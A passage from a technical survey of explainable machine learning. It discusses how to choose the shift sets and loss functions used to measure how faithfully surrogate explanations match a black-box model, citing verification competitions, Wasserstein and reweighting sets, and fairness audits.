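Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the latest competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), so a better tool was not readily available. The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and its easiest tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers are harder to verify because they combine more kinds of non-linear operations. The competition's two image transformers, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed,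 had only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and they labelled about 60% of small photos correctly. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, because the architecture and the size of the region matter at least as much.

Exact checking applies to surrogate explanations as well as circuits. One of the competition's tasks, LinearizeNN, concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, with about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. The task's designers approximated the network with a set of linear models, each for its own region. The verifier has to prove that throughout each region, the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the linear model's. This margin plays the role of $\varepsilon$. Some surrogates need no margin. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes "born-again trees",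 single decision trees that reproduce a tree ensemble exactly on every input, though finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

The same approach could check a linear explanation that ROPE fitted, if the black box were a small network and the auditor had its parameters. An auditor who can only query the black box can find counterexamples but can't prove that there are none. One competitor, SobolBox, uses only queries. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the region, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and checks whether any violates the property. Any violation it finds is real, but Kaulen and colleagues describe its verdict that none exists as "high-confidence but unsound".

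## Choosing the set of shifts

Every method for computing worst-case fidelity, from ROPE's linear programs to neural-network verifiers, takes the shift set $\mathcal{Q}$ as given. Someone therefore has to choose the set, even if they choose to leave it unrestricted. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, it includes those that put all their probability on a single input. An explanation that disagrees with $B$ on one possible patient then has a worst-case fidelity of 0, the same as one that disagrees on all of them.

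We can rank imperfect explanations using a restricted set of shifts, but the ranking depends on the set. Suppose $B$ labels patients high risk if they are at least 70 or pregnant, and the explanation may contain only one condition. At one hospital, 20% of patients are at least 70 and another 3% are pregnant. The rule "at least 70" has a fidelity of 97% there, and the rule "pregnant" has 80%. If $\mathcal{Q}$ also contains a maternity ward where every patient is pregnant and under 70, the worst-case fidelity of "at least 70" is 0, while that of "pregnant" is still 80%.

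### A no-free-lunch theorem

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved a theorem about this dependence. They studied why different methods explain the same prediction differently, and showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit a simple model to $B$ in some neighbourhood of the input $x_0$, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. LIME's neighbourhood consists of copies of $x_0$ with some features switched off. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient of $B$ over its neighbourhood, uses copies with normally distributed noise added.

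The theorem uses the distance between $B$ and the explanation class:

$$d(B,\mathcal{C}) = \min_{E \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(E(x), B(x))$$

Let $d(B,\mathcal{C})$ be the lowest maximum loss that any explanation in $\mathcal{C}$ can achieve over all inputs. According to the theorem, if an explanation $E$ in $\mathcal{C}$ has loss at most $\varepsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood of $x_0$, there is another neighbourhood in which its maximum loss is at least $d(B,\mathcal{C})$.

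To prove it, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the input on which $E$ has its largest loss, and let the second neighbourhood be the line segment from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$, with inputs spread evenly along it. The segment contains $x_{\text{adv}}$, so the maximum loss on it equals the maximum loss of $E$ over all inputs. This is at least $d(B,\mathcal{C})$, the lowest such maximum in the class.

For example, let $B(x) = x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 2, with straight lines as explanations and the absolute difference as the loss. The line $2x - 1/2$ has a maximum error of 0.5, the smallest of any line, so $d(B,\mathcal{C}) = 0.5$. To explain the output at $x = 0.5$, a local method might return the tangent $x - 1/4$. Its error is at most 0.01 for inputs within 0.1 of 0.5, but 2.25 at $x = 2$.

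The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the maximum loss in a neighbourhood, not the average. If $E$ fails only very close to $x_{\text{adv}}$, its average loss along the line can be near zero. Turning the theorem into a result about $L_Q(E)$ requires a $Q$ that puts all its probability on $x_{\text{adv}}$, even if such an input could never occur. The proof also never uses the good fit in the first neighbourhood. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, $d(B,\mathcal{C})$ is 1 unless the class contains an exact copy of $B$, so the theorem reduces to the fact that an inexact explanation is wrong somewhere.

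Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. This doesn't quite follow from the theorem, but their experiment supports it. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from countries' health and economic data, explained 100 predictions with each method, and altered the features that the method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, the prediction should stay almost the same. When they set those features to zero, LIME was among the best methods and SmoothGrad was not. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

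If $B$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, then $d(B,\mathcal{C}) = 0$ and the theorem gives no information. This could happen if a secret model turns out to be a short scoring rule. An exact copy is then the best explanation on every distribution, but fitting may not find it, as the example with two equal features shows. Han and colleagues therefore guarantee recovery of $B$ only when the fitting data span all possible inputs.

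### Sets that move the inputs

Each distribution in ROPE's set $\{P_\delta : \delta \in \Delta\}$ is made by adding the same $\delta$ to every data point. This works well for describing a laboratory instrument that starts to read five units too high, or general wage inflation. But it doesn't change the differences between patients, so it can't represent a population that becomes more varied.

ROPE's pointwise bound is based on an ∞-Wasserstein set, which *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists among the standard choices. Each input $x$ moves by its own $\delta(x) \in \Delta$. The set covers many small, unrelated changes, such as measurement errors, but excludes any distribution in which even a small share of the inputs has to move further than $\Delta$ allows.

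Other Wasserstein sets limit a kind of average instead. With $x$ drawn from $P$ and $x'$ from $Q$, the $p$-Wasserstein set contains every $Q$ for which

$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p} \leq r$$

where the infimum is over all ways of pairing the inputs of $P$ with those of $Q$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares this to reshaping one pile of sand into another at the lowest total cost. For $p = 1$ and a budget of 0.1 years of age, everyone can age by 0.1 years, or 1% of patients can age by ten years while the rest stay the same.

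All three sets depend on the features' units. A budget of 1 could mean one year of age or one prior arrest. If someone records age in months instead of years, the same budget permits only a twelfth of the original change in age. The person who scales the features therefore helps choose the shift set, perhaps without realising it.

### Sets that reweight existing data

Reweighting keeps the inputs that occur in the original data and changes how often each one occurs. The simplest version limits the increase:

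$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \Big\{Q : \frac{dQ}{dP}(x) \leq \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for all } x\Big\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, no kind of patient can become more than ten times as common. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes an equivalent set, which contains all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The paper uses this set to evaluate a model's accuracy, but the set also works for evaluating fidelity.

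Let $A$ be the region where $E$ and $B$ disagree, and let $d = P(A)$. A distribution in $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ gives $A$ at most $1/\alpha$ times its original probability, so disagreement is at most $d/\alpha$, and it cannot exceed 1. Some distribution in the set reaches this limit. If $d < \alpha$, multiply the weight of $A$ by $1/\alpha$ and scale down everything else. If $d \geq \alpha$, put all the probability on $A$. Therefore

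$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \text{dis}_Q(E,B) = \min\Big(1, \frac{d}{\alpha}\Big)$$

An explanation that disagrees with $B$ on 5% of the original inputs can disagree on 50% after a reweighting with $\alpha = 0.1$. Real shifts can be this large. The code for "mixed hyperlipidemia" was 9.5 times as common at the second of Bastani and colleagues' two healthcare providers as at the first, so a set that includes the shift between them needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.105 or less. At $\alpha = 0.105$, a 95% faithful explanation is guaranteed a fidelity of only about 53%. Its actual fidelity at the second provider could be much higher, because the bound is for the worst case, in which the patients who became more common are exactly those on whom the explanation and $B$ disagree.

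The formula has an awkward consequence. The worst-case disagreement depends on the explanation only through $d$, so an explanation with the lowest disagreement on $P$ also has the lowest worst case. For a loss of 0 or 1, optimising over all bounded reweightings gives no reason to choose a different explanation from ordinary fitting. (With a graded loss it can, because the worst case then depends on how large the largest losses are.)

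Li and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the weights depend only on a few core attributes, such as age and race. Suppose $E$ and $B$ disagree on 2% of patients under 60, who make up 70% of the data, and on 12% of older patients. Overall disagreement is again 5%. If the weights may depend only on these two age groups, the worst case at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 12% instead of 50%, and an explanation that agrees with $B$ more often on older patients can now score better even if its overall fidelity is slightly lower. With many or continuous attributes, few patients share the same values, so they first train a model to predict the loss from the attributes, then average the highest fraction $\alpha$ of the predicted losses and correct for the model's errors.

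They suggest two ways to choose $\alpha$. The first is to set it to the share of the data in the smallest group that matters. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the least common combination of race and an age of at least 50 covered 5% of patients, so they set $\alpha = 0.05$. The second is to fix the largest acceptable loss and report the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the worst-case loss within that limit. For example, if reweighting is unrestricted, the explanation disagrees with the model on 5% of patients, and the limit is 20%, then $\alpha = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25$, so fidelity is at least 80% in every subpopulation that contains at least a quarter of the patients.

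Reweighting misses every error on inputs outside the original data. The survey describes many sets, based on measures of divergence between distributions, that have this limitation by design. If the reference distribution is a sample of 404 patients, these sets only allow the weights of those 404 to change. Total variation sets without this restriction allow a share $r$ of the probability to move anywhere. The worst disagreement is then $d + r$, up to a maximum of 1, as long as the models disagree on at least one possible input.

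### Known groups, real datasets and interventions

If the groups that matter are known, the set can contain all their mixtures, $\{\sum_g w_g P_g\}$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs in group $g$ and the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, so it never exceeds the highest group loss. The lowest fidelity in any group is therefore the lowest over the whole set. This set covers any change in the groups' sizes but no change within a group, so an explanation that has high fidelity for women and for patients over 70 may still fail for women over 70.

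A set of named datasets, $\{Q_1, \dots, Q_m\}$, has the same mathematics, but the $Q_j$ come from other places or times. These datasets are realistic, even in ways that nobody would have thought to model, such as differences in two hospitals' coding habits. The weakness is that the next hospital may differ from all of those in the set.

An intervention replaces the value of one feature. It draws $v$ from a distribution $\nu$, independently of $x$, and turns $x$ into $(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, v, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$. The set contains the resulting distributions for every permitted feature $i$ and every permitted $\nu$. This set is the natural choice for finding out which features $B$ uses, because interventions separate features that normally occur together. It leaves out shifts that change several features at once.

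In causal models, an intervention fixes one variable but lets the variables that depend on it respond. This response can affect whether two rules agree. Suppose the hospital's software copies $x_1$ into $x_2$. Changing $x_1$ before the copy also changes $x_2$, so the rules $\mathbb{1}[x_1 \geq 0]$ and $\mathbb{1}[x_2 \geq 0]$ still agree. Overwriting $x_2$ after the copy leaves $x_1$ unchanged, so the rules no longer agree on every input.

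### The same explanation under different sets

These two rules, where $E$ tests $x_1$ and $B$ tests $x_2$, show how much the choice of shifts matters. Suppose both features equal the same standard normal variable $z$ on $P$. The size of a move is the sum of the absolute changes in the two features, with a budget of 1.

| Shift set | What it allows | Worst disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, including mixtures of groups within $P$ | Any weights on the original inputs | 0 |
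| One common translation | $x + \delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 \leq 1$ | 0.383 |
| Separate moves | $x + \delta(x)$ with $\lVert\delta(x)\rVert_1 \leq 1$ for every $x$ | 0.683 |
| Average budget (1-Wasserstein) | Moves with an average size of at most 1 | 1 |
| Intervention on one feature | $x_1$ or $x_2$ replaced by an independent value | 0.5 |
| Independent features | This one distribution | 0.5 |

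Reweighting never creates an input with $x_1 \neq x_2$, so $E$ and $B$ always agree. If every input is translated by the same vector $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, the features become $z + \delta_1$ and $z + \delta_2$. Their signs differ when $z$ lies between $-\delta_1$ and $-\delta_2$, an interval of length at most 1. Because $z$ is normal, it is most likely to fall in such an interval when the interval is centred on 0. The worst shift is therefore $(0.5, -0.5)$, under which $E$ and $B$ disagree with probability $\Pr[|z| < 0.5] = 0.383$.

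If we shift each input separately, we can use its whole budget to push one feature across zero. This works whenever $|z| < 1$, which has probability 0.683. Pushing a feature across zero requires a shift of about $|z|$, which averages 0.80, so an average budget of 1 is enough to make $E$ and $B$ disagree on every input.

Independence, the shift that motivated the definition by Lakkaraju and colleagues, lies outside reweighting, common translations and separate moves alike. Reweighting keeps the features equal, a translation keeps the difference between them constant, and separate moves keep the difference within 1. Independent standard normal features differ by more than 1 on 48% of inputs. A larger budget per input doesn't help, because the difference has no upper limit. (Separate moves could produce independence in the earlier example only because the features took just two values.)

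An explanation can therefore have a low worst-case loss over these three sets and still have a high loss under the motivating shift. For example, an explanation could copy $B$ when the features differ by at most 1 and return the opposite label otherwise. Its worst-case fidelity would be 100% over all three sets, but its fidelity would be 52% when the features are independent.

The 1-Wasserstein set includes the shift to independent features once the average budget reaches $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$, but at that budget it also includes distributions on which the original $E$ and $B$ always disagree. Interventions on one feature fit the motivating shift much better. Drawing a new $x_2$ from its original distribution makes the features independent, and disagreement is 0.5 for any choice of $\nu$.

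### An audit of fidelity across groups

Average fidelity can hide poor explanations for particular groups even without a shift. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens on four datasets. On each, the researchers trained a neural network and a logistic regression as black boxes on half the data, fitted explanations on another 30%, and kept 10% for testing. The global explanations were a shallow decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature.

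They used two measures. One subtracts the fidelity for the worst-served group from the average fidelity, which gives the fall in fidelity if the population came to consist only of that group. The other is the average difference between pairs of groups. The results for the neural networks, in percentage points, were:

| Prediction | Groups | Average minus worst group: additive model | Average minus worst group: tree | Mean gap between groups: additive model | Mean gap between groups: tree |
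|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5 races | 13.5 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 sexes | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2 races | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The gaps are small in three of the four datasets but large in the bar exam data, where a law school that relied on average fidelity would overestimate the explanation's quality for one group by more than ten points. Gaps could be larger for local explanations. LIME's fidelity to the income network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, although the paper's introduction gives 7% as the largest gap between groups.

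The worst-served group can be the majority. With two groups, the difference between the overall average and the worse group's average equals the better group's share of the data times the gap between the groups. For the tree on the income data, that difference is 1.1 and the gap is 3.4, so the better-served group made up about a third of the people and the worse-served group about two thirds. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, later treated men as the disadvantaged group in this dataset because women's incomes were easier to predict.

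Balagopalan and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps by retraining the explanations. For LIME, they fitted each local model once, then refitted it with more weight on the examples it got wrong. On a ranking-based measure of fidelity, this reduced the gaps for the neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. For the trees, they oversampled the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not reliably reduce the gaps, and it substantially increased them for the logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care. Neither method significantly affected overall fidelity.

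The disappointing result for the trees is weak evidence against the worst-case definition, because equal weights minimise the average loss over groups, not the highest. When the explanation is less faithful for the majority, as in the income data, oversampling the minority even reduces the weight of the group with the lower fidelity. A direct test would repeatedly raise the weight of whichever group has the lowest fidelity, until the lowest fidelity stops improving.

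Gaps in fidelity between groups on the original data can also grow after a shift. Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two equally large groups and removed part of one group's range on one feature from the training data. They used LIME to explain a neural network that had group membership as an input, and measured fidelity on the full population. The gap between the groups was 0.18 points with complete training data and 4.46 points when the training data covered only 20% of the restricted group's range. Both the network and LIME depended on the training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the robustness of a fixed explanation. But it suggests that checking known groups on the original data is not enough.

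### Between one environment and all of them

Researchers studying causal abstraction also have to choose a set that is neither too small nor too large. A structural causal model calculates each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) call the joint distribution of the noise terms the environment. They start with a detailed model and a simpler model of the same system, such as a six-variable model of lung cancer and a three-variable summary, and learn a map from the detailed variables to the simple ones. With a good map, intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

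Earlier definitions required this agreement either in one fixed environment or in all possible ones. Agreement in one environment may not survive a change, and nobody can collect data from all of them. Felekis and colleagues require it over a set of relevant environments, which in practice is a 2-Wasserstein ball around the observed environment $\hat\rho$:

$$\min_T \; \sup_{\rho \,\in\, \mathbb{B}_r(\hat\rho)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\iota}\big[e_T(\rho, \iota)\big]$$

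$T$ is a matrix that maps the detailed variables to the simple ones, $\iota$ is an intervention, and $e_T$ is the mismatch between the results of the two orders of operations. A radius $r$ of zero gives the definition with one environment, and as $r$ grows without limit, the definition approaches the one with all environments.

If the radius is large enough for the size of the sample, the ball provably contains the true environment with high probability. The required radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$ for $N$ samples and $k > 2$ variables. With six variables, halving the radius requires $2^6 = 64$ times as much data.

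This gives a principled radius, but other radii worked better in the tests. On images of coloured digits with added noise, the error was 22,201 without robustness, 215 with the theoretical radius of about 62 and 48 with a radius of 20. On the lung cancer model, when the real equations were non-linear, the theoretical radius of 0.11 gave an error of 500, worse than the 339 without robustness, while a radius of 4 gave 327. The theoretical radius was therefore about three times the better radius in the first case and about 36 times smaller than it in the second. The better radii were identified from the test results, so a user who doesn't know the coming shift couldn't find them this way.

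The failure on the lung cancer model occurs because the theorem covers only the uncertainty about the original distribution that comes from a limited sample. A hospital with a million patient records can estimate its own $P$ very precisely, so the theorem would give it a tiny radius, but the records don't show how different the next hospital will be.

On the linear problems, the non-robust map was slightly better when the test data contained no noise, and the robust map overtook it as the noise increased. On a non-linear version of the lung cancer model, the robust map was better even without noise.

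A surrogate receives the same inputs as $B$ and has to match its output on each one, whereas Felekis and colleagues compare distributions of outcomes after interventions. They learn the translation between two given models instead of the simpler model itself. Their method also requires knowing the causal structure of both models and which interventions correspond, and someone who can only query a black box usually knows neither. An advantage is that their shifts act on the noise terms, so a change in one variable carries through to the variables it causes.

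### How realistic the inputs should be

Researchers disagree about whether a shift set should include inputs that never occur in practice. Lakkaraju and colleagues favour a broad set because users often can't foresee the shift. A narrow set can also miss serious errors completely, as happens when two features are always equal and the set only reweights the observed data.

Li and colleagues object that the usual sets are chosen for "mathematical convenience" and often produce overly conservative models. The survey similarly criticizes sets that fix only summary statistics, because they always include some implausible distributions. For the two equal features, a set that requires each to have mean 0 and variance 1 includes the distribution with $x_2 = -x_1$, on which $E$ and $B$ always disagree.

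Including implausible distributions in the shift set can make an explanation less faithful on real patients, because a readable explanation can include only a few conditions. The earlier model $B$ labels patients high risk if they are at least 70 or pregnant. If the shift set contains the original hospital and an intervention that assigns pregnancy to every patient by a coin toss, the intervention makes half of the men and half of the 80-year-olds pregnant. In the resulting population, the rule "at least 70" disagrees with $B$ on 40% of patients and the rule "pregnant" on 10%. The worst-case definition therefore selects "pregnant", which lowers fidelity on the hospital's real patients from 97% to 80% in order to fit patients who cannot exist. The maternity ward led to the same choice, but there it protected fidelity on real patients.

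How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a hospital wants to predict how $B$ will treat its future patients, inputs that will never occur should carry no weight. If a court wants to know whether $B$ uses ethnicity, and ethnicity and neighbourhood almost always go together in the data, unusual or artificial combinations may be the only inputs that can show whether it does. The court should then ask for them explicitly. A model may behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so fidelity on one kind of input is weak evidence of fidelity on the other.

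Why two features are correlated also matters. Age in years and age in months match at every hospital, so it is harmless if $E$ uses one and $B$ the other. But two diagnosis codes may be correlated only because of one hospital's habits, and the correlation may not hold at another hospital.

One compromise is to move inputs freely but exclude impossible ones. This is easy when someone can write down the rule, such as no pregnant men, although the remaining set may not be convex, and ROPE's linear program requires a convex set. It is harder when the rule has to be learned from data. A filter that rejects combinations absent from the first hospital's records would exclude pregnant men, but it would also exclude real combinations that occur only at the second hospital.

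## Choosing the loss that compares explanation and model

A shift set fixes the data on which $E$ has to match $B$, but not what counts as a match. Suppose $B$ gives a patient a 0.51 probability of having diabetes and $E$ gives the same patient 0.99. If both models label patients high risk from 0.5 upwards, the labels agree and the label loss is 0. The squared error is $(0.99-0.51)^2 \approx 0.23$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another, is

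$$0.51 \ln\frac{0.51}{0.99} + 0.49 \ln\frac{0.49}{0.01} \approx 1.57$$

from $B$ to $E$, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

These differences also affect robustness. Suppose both models give every patient at one hospital a probability of 0.99, and at a second hospital $B$ gives everyone 0.51 while $E$ still gives 0.99. Fidelity is 100% at both hospitals, so $E$ is perfectly robust under label loss, but the squared error rises from 0 to 0.23. If $B$ gives everyone at a third hospital 0.51 and $E$ gives them 0.49, fidelity is 0%, although the squared error is only 0.0004 and the KL divergence 0.0008.

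| Loss | Formula | A use it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Label disagreement | $\mathbb{1}[E(x) \neq B(x)]$, for labels | Predicting decisions that depend only on the label |
| Squared error | $(E(x)-B(x))^2$ | Predicting a risk score or a price |
| KL divergence | $\sum_c B_c(x) \ln \frac{B_c(x)}{E_c(x)}$, over classes $c$ | Checking probabilities, especially small ones |
| Largest error over a region $Z$ | $\max_{z \in Z} \lvert E(z)-B(z) \rvert$ | Enforcing a limit that no input may exceed |
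| Difference in gradients | $\lVert \nabla E(x) - \nabla B(x) \rVert^2$ | Predicting the effect of small changes in the features |
| Difference in structure | $\lVert w_E - w_B \rVert$ for coefficients, or the number of shared rules | Checking whether a method recovers a known readable model |

### Labels, scores and probabilities

Label disagreement suits a court that sees only "high risk" or "low risk", and it is the only option if $B$ returns just labels. If doctors see the score, the loss needs to distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

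A low squared error limits label disagreement only when few inputs lie near the cut-off. Take any margin $m$. Where $B(x)$ is at least $m$ away from 0.5, $E$ has to be wrong by at least $m$ to return the other label, so the squared error there is at least $m^2$. Therefore

$$\text{dis}_Q(E,B) \leq \Pr\nolimits_Q\big[\lvert B(x)-0.5\rvert < m\big] + \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[(E(x)-B(x))^2\big]$$

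With an average squared error of 0.01 and a margin of 0.3, the last term is 11%. At a hospital where 5% of patients fall within the margin, fidelity is therefore at least 84%. If most patients are borderline, the bound is almost uninformative. A shift towards such patients can lower fidelity without increasing the squared error.

KL divergence heavily penalizes an explanation that treats an outcome as nearly impossible when $B$ does not. If $B$ gives 0.01 and $E$ gives 0, the squared error is 0.0001 but the divergence is infinite. A surrogate tree can easily return 0, because a leaf may contain only patients whom $B$ labelled low risk. A single patient to whom $E$ gives 0 and $B$ does not makes the average loss infinite, so anyone using this loss has to keep the probabilities in $E$ away from 0 and 1. The divergence also depends on its direction. In the opening example, it is 1.57 from $B$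 to $E$ but 0.62 from $E$ to $B$. For two classes, the divergence is always at least $2(E(x)-B(x))^2$, so a low divergence guarantees a low squared error, but not the reverse.

Balagopalan and colleagues define fidelity without fixing the measure, and they use three: label agreement, average error, and a score for how well $E$ ranks the inputs that $B$ labels positive above the others. An explanation that always returned half of $B$'s probability would rank patients exactly as $B$ does. It would suit a clinic that treats the ten patients at greatest risk, but it would label a patient high risk only if $B$ were certain. The formula for $L_Q(E)$ doesn't cover ranking scores, because it averages losses on single inputs and a ranking score compares pairs of inputs.

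### Tolerances, conditional averages and maximum errors

Users may not care about errors below some size. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest choosing a handful of local explanations either to maximise coverage, which is the share of inputs on which the loss is within a tolerance, or to minimise the average loss. These goals can conflict. Suppose one explanation has a loss of 0.1 on every input, and another has no loss on 90% of inputs and a loss of 2 on the rest. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first has 0% coverage and an average loss of 0.1, while the second has 90% coverage and an average loss of 0.2. Choosing by coverage would therefore select the explanation that is badly wrong on a tenth of the inputs.

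Both goals also score each input with the explanation in the set that fits it best. For a classifier with two labels, a set that contains only "always high risk" and "always low risk" would therefore get full coverage and no loss. On new data, the score is meaningful only if a rule assigns inputs to explanations without using $B$'s output. Lakkaraju and colleagues' rule assigns each input to the explanation whose representative input is nearest.

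An average over all inputs also may not answer the question of a person whose own case is being explained. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, consider a loan applicant who is approved and told that the reasons were an income above a threshold and a low debt ratio. The applicant would want to know how often others who meet both conditions are rejected. Let $x$ be the applicant, described by yes-or-no features coded as 1 and −1, and let $w$ be a linear explanation with $w \cdot x = B(x)$. Koriche and colleagues define two errors:

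$$F = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(w \cdot z, B(z))\big], \qquad R = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(B(z), B(x)) \mid w \cdot z = w \cdot x\big]$$

$F$ is the average loss over all inputs $z$ in a neighbourhood of $x$, while $R$ is the average over only those inputs that are indistinguishable from $x$ under the explanation. If these inputs make up a share $a$ of the neighbourhood, they contribute $aR$ to $F$, so $R$ is at most $F/a$. For example, if $F$ is 0.02 and these inputs are a tenth of the applicants in the neighbourhood, their average loss can be as high as 0.2.

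Koriche and colleagues prove that $R \leq (1+e^{-\sigma})^k F$ for an explanation with at most $k$ features, provided that the probability of $z$ in the neighbourhood is multiplied by $e^{-\sigma}$ for every feature that differs from $x$. With five features, the factor is 1.9 at $\sigma = 2$ but 32 at $\sigma = 0$, where all inputs are equally likely. A small $R$ does not imply a small $F$, because an explanation can be excellent for everyone it groups with the applicant and poor for everyone else. Selecting by average loss may therefore discard such an explanation.

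The largest error over a region is a stricter measure than any average error over it. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) uses the largest error to compare a model with a trusted reference model over a stated set of inputs, and warns that a large deviation need not indicate a danger, because two models may differ for good reasons. A large deviation does count against an explanation, because its purpose is to match $B$.

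### Differences in slope

Two models can have nearly the same outputs and very different slopes. Let

$$E(x) = B(x) + \varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon^2), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, so the squared error is at most 0.0001 on every distribution, and $E$ is robust to any shift. The slopes differ by $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)$, which reaches 100. For inputs spread evenly over a range much wider than one ripple, the squared difference in slope averages about 5,000. (With a readable $E$, the ripple is more likely to be in $B$, but the arithmetic is the same.)

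Whether the ripple matters depends on how far the user intends to move an input. An output error of at most 0.01 changes the effect of any move by at most 0.02, by the bound on single-feature effects. A doctor who asks how ten more years of age would change the output can ignore an error that small. But the ripple matters if a program uses the slope to search for the smallest change that would alter a decision, because the slope may point in the wrong direction.

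Han and colleagues call the squared difference in gradients the gradient-matching loss. They show that SmoothGrad minimises it, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from zero to the input, whereas LIME minimises squared error. If the loss is zero throughout a neighbourhood, $E$ and $B$ have the same gradient everywhere in it. Integrating both sides gives

$$B(x) = E(x) + C$$

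for some constant $C$, which the loss cannot determine. An explanation that overstated every patient's risk by 0.4 would have a gradient-matching loss of zero on every distribution, although it would label many low-risk patients high risk.

For a linear explanation $w \cdot x + b$, the loss determines $w$ but not $b$, and Han and colleagues suggest setting $b = B(0)$. This recovers $B$ exactly if $B$ is linear, which is the case they analyse. If $B$ is curved, the explanation's output can be far from $B$'s, even at the input being explained. For example, $B(x) = x^2$ has slope 6 at $x = 3$, so setting $b = B(0) = 0$ gives the explanation $6x$, which outputs 18 at $x = 3$ instead of 9. Choosing $b$ so that the explanation and $B$ agree at $x = 3$ gives $6x - 9$, which is also close to $B$ nearby.

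The integration step also requires $B$ to be smooth and the inputs to form one connected region. Random forests are not smooth. Suppose a forest approximates the line $x$ by a staircase with steps of 0.01. Its slope is zero except at the jumps, so the explanation $E(x) = x$ has a gradient-matching loss of 1 even though it is always within 0.01 of the forest's output. A constant explanation has a loss of zero, so anyone who used this loss to choose an explanation would conclude that the feature has no effect.

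For smooth models, the choice between the two losses sometimes makes no difference. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, uses the same normally distributed noise as SmoothGrad but minimises squared error. Han and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the two methods converge to the same explanation. With normal noise, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average slope of the function. This isn't true of every distribution: for $B(x) = x^3$ with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.9.

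### When a fairness audit dictates the loss

Suppose an auditor reads $E$ to find out whether $B$ labels one group high risk more often than another. The auditor needs the demographic-parity gap, which is the average output in group 1 minus the average output in group 0. Write $G(B)$ and $G(E)$ for the gaps of the two models, and let $r_g$ be the average of $E(x) - B(x)$ in group $g$, with its sign. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

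$$G(E) - G(B) = r_1 - r_0$$

The proof replaces $E(x)$ with $B(x)$ plus the residual $E(x) - B(x)$. The average output of $E$ in group $g$ is then the average output of $B$ plus the average residual $r_g$. The difference between two groups' average outputs under $E$ therefore equals the difference under $B$ plus the difference between their average residuals. Balagopalan and colleagues say the replacement is valid when $E$ closely approximates $B$, but the identity holds for any two models.

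Ordinary fidelity is unsuitable here because it ignores the sign of the errors. Suppose $B$ labels half of each group high risk, and $E$ agrees with $B$ on 90% of each group. If all of $E$'s errors in group 1 are false alarms and all those in group 0 are missed cases, then $r_1 = 0.1$ and $r_0 = -0.1$. $E$ shows a gap of 20 percentage points where $B$ has none, although fidelity is high and equal in both groups. Now suppose $E$ returns the opposite of $B$'s label for everyone. Fidelity is 0, but the errors cancel within each group, so $E$ shows the correct gap.

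The second case shows that the difference in signed residuals can't serve as the only loss, because an explanation can score perfectly on it and still be wrong about every individual. High fidelity limits the error in the gap, because the absolute value of $r_g$ is at most the share of group $g$ on which the models disagree. If fidelity is 98% in both groups, the gap computed from $E$ is off by at most four points. The auditor can check the residuals on each shifted dataset using only the outputs of the two models and each person's group. Equal group fidelity, which Balagopalan and colleagues examined in their audit, doesn't guarantee that the gap is accurate.

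They add that similar theorems hold for other definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity, for example, compares the groups only among people whose true label is positive, so the residuals must be averaged over those people. This creates an exception to the rule that a label-rule shift can't affect how well a fixed $E$ matches a fixed $B$. If the true labels change, the average covers different people, and an explanation that gave the correct gap before may stop doing so even though no input or output has changed.

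### Differences in structure

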